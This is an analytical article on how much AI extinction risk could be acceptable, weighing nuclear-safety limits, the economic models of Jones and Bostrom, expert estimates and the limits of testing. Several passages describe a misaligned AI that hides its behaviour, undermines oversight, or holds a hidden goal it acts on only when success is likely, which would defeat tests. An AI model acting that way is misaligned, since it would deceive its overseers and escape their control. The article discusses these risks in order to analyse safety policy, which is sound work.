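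### Russell's threshold

Stuart Russell has proposed the best-known figure for AI, which he explained in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, then the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

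Russell also gave the figure under oath, as an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. His pre-trial testimony from December 2025 became public around the trial in 2026. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the human race would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), the judge told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe on the stand.

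The nuclear half of the derivation is weak. ONR's figure of 1 in 10 million is for accidents that kill at least 100 people, and it is the level below which inspectors stop pursuing the risk. The risk becomes unacceptable only at a level a hundred times higher. International targets for severe damage to a reactor core are looser, at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for older plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. The actual record is worse than these targets. At least five power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

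Russell's starting point also varies. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying there that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million per year. Koch writes in *Germansplaining* that Russell used 1 in a million at a conference in Munich.

Russell starts from a limit stricter than the rules for meltdowns, but he then tightens it for extinction by far less than the curves regulators use for large accidents would require. He makes it only 10 to 100 times stricter, although extinction would kill 820,000 times as many people as a nuclear accident with 10,000 victims. The resulting limit is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from nuclear safety policy.

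The asteroid comparison is a better argument for the same figure. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million per year. Humanity has always lived with that risk, and it seems fair to require that a new technology not add noticeably to it. But Ord estimates the total natural risk, mostly from supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If we use that as the background, the limit becomes 1 in a million per year, a hundred times higher.

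The unit also affects how far the risk from present AI exceeds Russell's limit. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but in New Delhi he put the factor at 10 to 50 million. Much of this difference disappears once we separate total risk from yearly risk. A company executive who says there's a 10% chance of extinction usually means the total, which is 10 million times larger than 1 in 100 million. Spread over a century, that 10% is about 0.1% per year, which is 100,000 times too high. ONR would object to this averaging, because it tells operators not to justify a period of high risk by averaging it over a longer one. Either way, the risk that the executives describe is far above the limit.

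### Counting the expected deaths

The table makes these limits easier to compare by multiplying each probability of extinction by 8.2 billion, the number of people alive.

| Risk of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, once | The two engineers' estimate in the airliner example | 820 million in total |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | ONR's upper line for one member of the public | 820,000 per year |
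| 3 in a million, once | The limit attributed to Compton | 24,600 in total |
| 1 in a million per year | ONR's "broadly acceptable" line for one person | 8,200 per year |
| 1 in 100 million per year | Russell's testimony | 82 per year |
| 1 in a billion per year | The stricter end of Russell's range | 8 per year |
| 10⁻¹⁵ per year | Kent's comparison with radiation policy | 0.000008 per year |

By this measure Russell's limit isn't extreme. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 82 people in a little over half an hour. A limit of 1 in a million per year would allow 8,200 expected deaths a year, which few governments would accept from a single industry without large benefits in return. For anyone who thinks the risk is 10%, it hardly matters which of the lower rows is right, because 10% is a thousand times higher than even the 1 in 10,000 that ONR considers unacceptable over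 a year.

Expected deaths may still understate how bad extinction would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. At today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second only 82 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild civilization and have descendants for a very long time.

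People who give no weight to future generations might still want a stricter limit than one based on expected deaths, because a society can recover from 82 separate deaths a year but not from extinction. The steeper Dutch curve reflects a similar judgement about much smaller disasters, since it treats one accident with 1,000 victims as worse than 1,000 accidents with one victim each. How much worse to consider the larger disaster is a value judgement that can't be derived from expected deaths.

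### Is a superintelligence enough like a reactor?

Regulators weigh a risk against its benefits. Koch reports that Russell himself attributed the tolerance for nuclear risk to the clear benefits of nuclear power and to safeguards that engineers can quantify. A limit of 1 in 100 million per year doesn't account for benefits. Someone who expects superintelligence to end most disease could accept the method used for nuclear power and still arrive at a much higher limit.

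Nuclear engineers also have failure data. Suppose the main pumps that cool a reactor fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening together is 1 in 10 million per year. Engineers estimate each failure rate from pumps and switches that have run for decades in many plants. A superintelligence has no track record, and nobody knows how to divide one into parts with known failure rates. Whether anyone could demonstrate such a low probability another way is a separate problem.

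Even ONR doesn't apply its numerical limits to security against theft and sabotage, because an "intelligent adversary" plans and adapts, so nobody can estimate the risk the way they would for a faulty pump. Instead, it makes a qualitative judgement based on the threat, the target's vulnerability and the possible consequences. A misaligned superintelligence that hides what it is doing would be much more like a saboteur than a faulty pump. So for the scenario that worries Russell most, the relevant nuclear precedent may be the security rules rather than the figure he starts from.

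There is also no agreement on whose releases a limit covers, or over what period. A limit of 1 in 100 million per year might cover the whole world or one company. If it covers the world, developers have to share it among all their releases. A yearly limit doesn't fit a one-off risk, so somebody has to decide how many years' worth of risk to allow at once. A century's worth would be 1 in a million, and a thousand years' worth 1 in 100,000.

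Risk is easier to measure for aircraft than for AI because everyone knows what counts as a flight hour or a crash. Russell says in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that developers should have to prove their systems safe, but concedes that "safe" is hard to define for AI and fairly simple for an aeroplane. Safety standards normally begin with a product's intended use, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that developers of general-purpose AI must look well beyond intended uses. Some researchers have started to adapt nuclear and aviation methods to AI, but they have done little of this work so far.

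Russell's policy doesn't depend much on the exact figure. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he describes safety requirements as a barrier across the track, which a developer can pass only by demonstrating that its system has the necessary properties. Sometimes he asks for certainty, which no numerical threshold could give. He told Whitworth that superintelligence is like a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands, and that we can't get on unless we are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job, a standard no airliner has ever met.

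HSE's approach to risks that nobody can quantify well may be a better model for AI than any of the numerical limits. For these risks, its officials give more weight to how bad the outcome would be than to how likely it seems, and they don't treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. They ask for stricter measures when the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations, and superintelligence could cause both kinds of harm. They consider a ban if the benefits can't justify the risk. This approach supports being much more careful with superintelligence than with reactors, but it doesn't settle whether the limit should be 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, and someone still has to estimate the benefits.

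## Could the benefits justify a higher risk?

Regulators tolerate some risk from nuclear plants because people want the electricity. How much risk to tolerate from superintelligence also depends on how much it would benefit people if it worked. Two sets of models estimate how much risk those benefits could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023; later version published in a journal in 2024), weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction. Bostrom's surgery comparison rests on a series of models about lifespan. Both sets of models can justify risks of 30% or more, but changing one or two assumptions lowers the figure to a few percent.

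### Growth against extinction

Jones imagines a planner who decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While it runs, each person's consumption grows at rate g, from c₀ today to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a chance δ that everyone dies, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors consume c forever.

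The planner needs an exchange rate between income and survival. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. In the United States, this gives a value of about $10 million per life, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, a ratio Jones calls v.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g but brings an expected loss of δ × v, so it is worthwhile as long as v is below g/δ. Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%, which makes the limit 10. Since v is 6 today, the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar does less for them and they have more to lose by dying. When v reaches 10, the planner switches the AI off.

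How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are. Consumption then has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years, so the planner accepts a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, in exchange for that growth.

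When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Utility is now 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% figure for δ. If δ is 2%, the limit g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of γ. With logarithmic utility, doubling δ therefore cuts the best running time from 40 years to zero. The answer also depends on how rich people are. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American is still richer than most people in the world. With δ at 2% and γ at 2, that person has a v of 2.5 and would want to run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of 10%.

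In a second model, Jones puts all the risk at the moment people adopt the AI and compares the result with ordinary growth of 2% a year. If the AI immediately gave everyone unlimited consumption, then with γ at 2 their well-being would rise from 6 to 7, which would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people to almost 7 as well. After discounting, this cuts the value of getting there at once by about half, so the highest acceptable risk is 7.1%. With γ at 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing.

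### What longer lives are worth

So far the AI has only made people richer. Jones then supposes it also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction the planner should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
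|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives matter so much because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. A rich person gets little from another dollar, but in this model the hundred-and-fiftieth year of life is as good as the fiftieth, apart from a small discount for coming later. With Jones's discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of a life by a third. That alone would justify a risk of 25%, so when γ is 2 or 3, nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from medicine rather than growth.

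Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the discount rate does, which agrees with the argument from future generations. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. That figure is so high partly because the birth rate is held fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a variant where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

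Jones's 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same $10 million value of life to spending on safety. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average American consumption. So even people who care only about themselves should be willing to give up a lot of growth, or spend heavily on safety, to remove a 1% risk. The estimate is rough, because the $10 million comes from choices about much smaller risks and nobody can give up two and a half years of consumption at once. But it makes building superintelligence while spending little on safety hard to defend.

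### Where Bostrom's 97% comes from

Bostrom counts years of life and leaves out income. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. He then supposes that superintelligence would produce treatments that keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

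If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life with a launch and 40 without one. The two are equal when x = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom has told critics that the 97% figure only shows when launching would raise life expectancy. He does not call that risk acceptable, and he has said that the figure ignores who gets the extra years and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the first. The model also compares only launching now with never launching. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay.

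### When waiting stops being worth it

Delaying superintelligence can also make it safer, just as a patient can postpone surgery until the surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people die at an annual rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the annual death rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400.

Let P be the current risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which research reduces it. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about r × P. It also costs the lives of those who die during the year and whom a successful launch would have saved, which is m₀ × (1 − P). Against this cost we can set a small credit of m₁, for the year that people live through before the launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

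rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

People should wait as long as each year's research gains more value by lowering the risk than is lost to that year's deaths. They should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. The next year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. The loss from deaths during that year would be 2.5% × 80%, also about two points. The gain is very slightly larger, so the best time to launch is in eight months, when the risk is 18.6%.

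| Risk removed each year | Wait if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Risk at which waiting ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

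(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The last column, which follows from the formula, is the most surprising. It implies that if safety research is going badly, people should launch at a risk of 69%, because waiting would gain them so little. The rate of progress in safety research matters more than anything else in the model, and nobody has measured it.

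The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come toward the end of that period. At the actual death rate, the year of waiting in the 20% example would lower a person's chance of surviving by about 0.6 percentage points through ordinary deaths, but raise it by two points through reduced risk. People should then keep waiting until the risk fell to about 6%, which would take 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of those now alive will rise as they age.

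The same rule works when the aim is to save humanity rather than to lengthen individual lives. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger of facing engineered plagues, nuclear war and hostile AI without its help. The next table applies the rule to several possible losses from delay, assuming research removes 10% of the risk each year.

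| What a year of waiting costs | Yearly rate | Risk at which waiting ends |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 18.6% |
| Deaths, at the actual world rate | 0.76% | 6.1% |
| Extinction from other causes, if that risk is high | 1% | 8.7% |
| Extinction from other causes, if that risk is low | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and the table shows why. But someone who cares mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques could backfire by making such a person confident enough to launch while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

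Under Bostrom's rule, the remaining delay gets shorter as people wait, because the risk falls. One critic argues that the rule would instead postpone superintelligence forever. Because the model counts only the people alive at the time, the critic expects a three-year wait calculated today to be three years again next year. This would be true if nothing else changed. But in the 20% example, the risk falls to about 19.3% after four months, and the model then gives a further wait of four months.

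Bostrom does worry about endless postponement for a different reason. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to jump in a minute later. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

### Is the thousandth year worth as much as the first?

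So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times better than one of 40. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in steps. Each row of the table below keeps the changes made in the rows above it, and research again removes 10% of the risk a year. The break-even column follows from his formulas.

| Assumption | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait if the risk is now 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
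| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good afterwards | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Additional life is worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A 3% discount rate more than halves the 97%, because it reduces the present value of a 1,400-year life to 33 years and that of a 40-year life to 18. The waiting times change less, except when research is slow. If the risk starts at 80% and research removes only 1% of it each year, the waiting times in the four rows are 14, 76, 27 and 32 years.

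The figure of 1,400 years, which some readers thought was arbitrary, matters less than they suggest. In the basic timing model, even an infinite lifespan would raise the risk at which waiting ends only from 18.6% to 19.2%. If a successful superintelligence had just a 10% chance of producing the cures, waiting would still end at a risk of about 15%, because a small chance of a very long life is worth a great deal when every year counts equally.

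The last row of the table gives each additional year less value by raising the total number of years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from studies in health economics. On this scale, a person should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Bostrom remarks that few people would take that bet at a 50% chance of death, and 40% is not much lower. The estimates come from research on ordinary lifespans, and applying them to 1,400 years is a guess.

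The acceptable risk would fall much further if the value of extra years levelled off completely, as the value of consumption does in Jones's model when γ is 2. Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom disagrees, arguing that extra years seem less attractive in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence could change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most one month out of a year of life in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk the years they have left to gain another thousand.

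### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom doubts that safety research progresses steadily. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it in a confined setting and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one version, safety research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% from then on. If the system is available now and the initial risk is 5%, the best pause lasts 3.6 months. For an initial risk of 20% or 50% it lasts 1.3 years, and for 80% or more it lasts 6.3 years. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk roughly in half, so an initial risk of 50% would fall to 26% by launch.

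Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should generally reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose AGI is five years away, research until then removes 5% of the risk a year, and the planner can speed up development. Five years of research before AGI would remove 23% of the risk, while 1.3 years of research on the finished system would remove 48%. If the risk is now 20% or 50%, the planner should get to AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than by default. If the risk is 80%, the planner should not speed up development, and should pause for 2.2 years after AGI arrives.

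The recommended pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end exactly when Bostrom assumed research would slow down. The model therefore supports a sensible rule, which is to pause for as long as research is going fast. It doesn't establish how long that will be, because the dates depend on guesses about work that nobody has started.

The advice also assumes that people can safely hold a finished system before deploying it. One reader compared the plan to accelerating toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. If Christiano is right that a misaligned AI would hide its behavior and undermine oversight, the system might be most dangerous while researchers are studying it, and hurrying to build it would bring that danger sooner.

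Bostrom argues for a late pause partly because an early one could do harm. People who had paused for no visible reason might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively once it ended. A short pause could also become a permanent ban. He says the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

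In a final version, the planner doesn't know the risk and must learn about it from tests. Each test fails with a probability equal to the risk, so a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times out of ten. Such tests can reveal a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish these two. A policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing does better than a launch date fixed in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

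### Whose interests count?

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, many of the objections were to its moral starting point, which counts only the length and quality of the lives of people alive now. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic said that earlier generations, following the same reasoning, would have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago.

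Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole of ethics. He was working out what follows from one part of ethics, as he did for future generations in earlier papers. He grants that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, but notes that people also love their parents, who have less time left. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

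That last point is probably true, but people can care about humanity's survival without giving future generations equal weight. The reader who found the misprint tested how much a little of this concern would matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 20% example, they would then wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years, or at least 28 years if people would give up half of their life expectancy. The sacrifice achieves nothing, however, where research makes no progress.

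Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic concluded that the first model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan to kill 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but the gamble seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors of the plan could rebuild.

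Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. The plan would also leave people with very unequal outcomes, while the gamble treats everyone alike. These differences are real, but they only explain why the plan is especially bad and don't show that the gamble is acceptable. Jones makes the same simplification, treating the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

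Even among people who think only of themselves, the best risk to accept varies a lot. Under Bostrom's formula, if research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with ten years left should launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. He adds that people who are poor or sick have less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner. This assumes that the worst off would get the treatments, since anyone who never received them would take the same risk for a much smaller benefit. One commenter feared that whoever controlled the superintelligence would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models have no outcome worse than death, and including one would lower the acceptable risk.

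### Could narrower AI provide the cures?

In both models, medical advances justify most of the acceptable risk, so it matters whether those advances require superintelligence. Some of Bostrom's critics say he presents a false choice between superintelligence and no progress. AI systems built for biology, without general abilities or much freedom to act, might provide many of the same treatments at far less risk.

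Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, most of them could expect to be alive in 50 years, and waiting that long would harm them less than waiting ten years does today. He also calls better longevity medicine a good way to lengthen the optimal delay. But he points out that progress has been slow, and that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If AI short of superintelligence could speed this up, he sees that as another reason to pause as late as possible.

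The critics' best point is that he never estimates how likely such medicine is. He considers eight scenarios for the pace of safety research, but his main tables assume that the death rate stays the same until superintelligence arrives. When he instead assumes that the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 in one scenario, and to 14.9 with a lower discount rate.

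The effect is larger in the basic model. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, people facing an initial risk of 20% should wait 6.6 years and launch when the risk reaches 10%, again assuming that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If medicine cut the death rate by 90%, they should wait about 24 years and launch at 1.7%. Curing diseases with narrower AI therefore weakens the case for taking a large risk to build superintelligence, and someone who wants both longer lives and a low risk has good reason to fund that medical research first.

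## Can anyone show that the risk is low enough?

The limits discussed so far range from Russell's 1 in 100 million per year to the 18.6% at which waiting ends in one of Bostrom's examples. None of them is useful unless someone can say how large the risk is. Many people have estimated it, but none of them measured it, and it's doubtful that anyone could measure it precisely enough to show that it is negligible.

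### What the estimates cover

In the largest survey, published in 2024 and now mostly of historical interest, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. According to Smith, the median answer was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was 15% to 20%. Later, smaller surveys produced similar numbers.

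Some people close to the work give higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, estimates about 50%, according to Glavred's Russian-language news report *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. Christiano's lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), also give roughly 50%, but for a different event. Axios reports estimates by Hinton and Hubinger. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) covers two groups of forecasters. One includes "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, who made their estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

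| Whose estimate | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | about 50% | Superintelligence kills everyone | Depends mostly on the next ten years or less |
| Christiano | about 50% | AI takes over, if people build it as fast as they can | None given |
| Nine expert forecasters | 30.5% | AI kills most of humanity | By 2200 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Hubinger | above 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
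| AI researchers (median) | 5–10% | Extinction or something similarly bad | None given |
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Human extinction | By 2100 |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake because the events and conditions differ. Christiano's figure, for instance, is for a case where people take no special care. He expects the risk to be lower with realistic policies, though still exceptionally high.

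Many sceptics don't give a number. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises an article by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the extinction scenarios confuse intelligence with power. He argues that an AI trying to turn the planet into paperclips would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and a public backlash. He also argues that an engineered virus that killed its victims quickly would have little chance to spread. Other sceptics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), say that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

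These arguments cast more doubt on extinction than on catastrophe. Walsh himself says that the remaining nuclear weapons could kill about half of humanity, and that AI-generated false intelligence could push armies toward using them. The planning permission argument also assumes that the AI acts openly while people can still enforce the law, and Christiano expects a misaligned system to avoid doing that.

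Even the lowest figure in the table, a 0.38% chance of extinction, amounts to 31 million expected deaths. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that risk is about 5,000 times Russell's limit.

### Nobody has counted anything

Actuaries base death rates on counts of actual deaths. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no such counts to use, and the figures in the table are judgements about how convincing various arguments are. Irving is unusually open about this. For years he put the risk between 10% and 90% and didn't feel able to narrow it down, then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle of that range.

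The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want. She suspects the superforecasters are closest to the truth, but thinks estimates this far apart mostly show that "we are clueless".

That may be so, but people still have to decide whether to build superintelligence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When one option is to do nothing, rough expert judgement is all there is to go on, and the worse the possible outcome, the less evidence should be needed to take a warning seriously.

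Being clueless also makes it harder to call the risk negligible. Suppose you think Walsh is almost certainly right, but you allow a 1% chance that Hubinger's side is right and the risk is 10%. Your estimate then has to be at least 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times Russell's limit for a whole century. To get down to his limit, you would have to be 99.999% sure that Hubinger is wrong, and hardly anyone can justify that much confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

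### How much testing would it take?

Engineers often show that something rarely fails by running it many times. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in a million, they need about 3 million trials without a failure, because a system that fails with a probability of 1 in a million has just under a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999999 to the power of 3,000,000). If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million trials in total. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million trials without a failure.

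Three million trials is not a lot for a chatbot, since a popular one probably has that many conversations in a day. It is harder to make the trials independent and similar to the situation people are worried about.

Three million conversations with one model all involve the same trained system, so if training gave it a hidden goal, it has that goal in every conversation. If it acts on the goal only when it has a good chance of succeeding, every conversation without that chance will look fine. A direct test would require giving a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over the world three million times. Someone who wanted to test whether a training method reliably produces safe systems would have to train three million systems with it.

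Much simpler software has the same problem. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered aircraft control software that was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). So testers would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing before it had a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

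Littlewood and Strigini then looked at whether other evidence could fill the gap. Good working practices help, but nobody knows by how much. Separate teams can write versions of the same program as backups for one another, but they tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, worked as specified. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that designers shouldn't let safety depend on software being more reliable than anyone can check.

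Unlike flight software, an AI model has no complete specification to check it against, which makes its safety harder to show. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about the next, so much of the record has to be built up again.

### The safety argument might be wrong

If testing can't establish a tiny probability, perhaps theory can. The collider reviews, for example, relied mostly on known physics.

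The limit of this approach is the subject of a paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a 1 in a billion chance of happening, that is the chance if the expert's argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

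The first term is the risk if the argument is right, and the second is the risk if it is wrong, each weighted by how likely that is. Suppose the argument gives a risk of 1 in a billion, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed. The first term is about 1 in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the expert's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake, so a more precise calculation along the same lines would hardly help.

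A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and papers can be wrong without being retracted. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though their staff have strong reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

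*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is even a one in a trillion chance of a relevant error in the physics, we learn almost nothing from his figure except that he was very confident.

For most estimates, a flawed argument could as easily have overstated the danger as understated it. But an estimate of 1 in a billion can barely fall, and it could rise a great deal. This is also why the two sides of the AI dispute don't need equally good arguments. A small chance of flawed reasoning barely changes an estimate of 10%, but someone who puts the risk at 1 in a billion needs to be nearly infallible.

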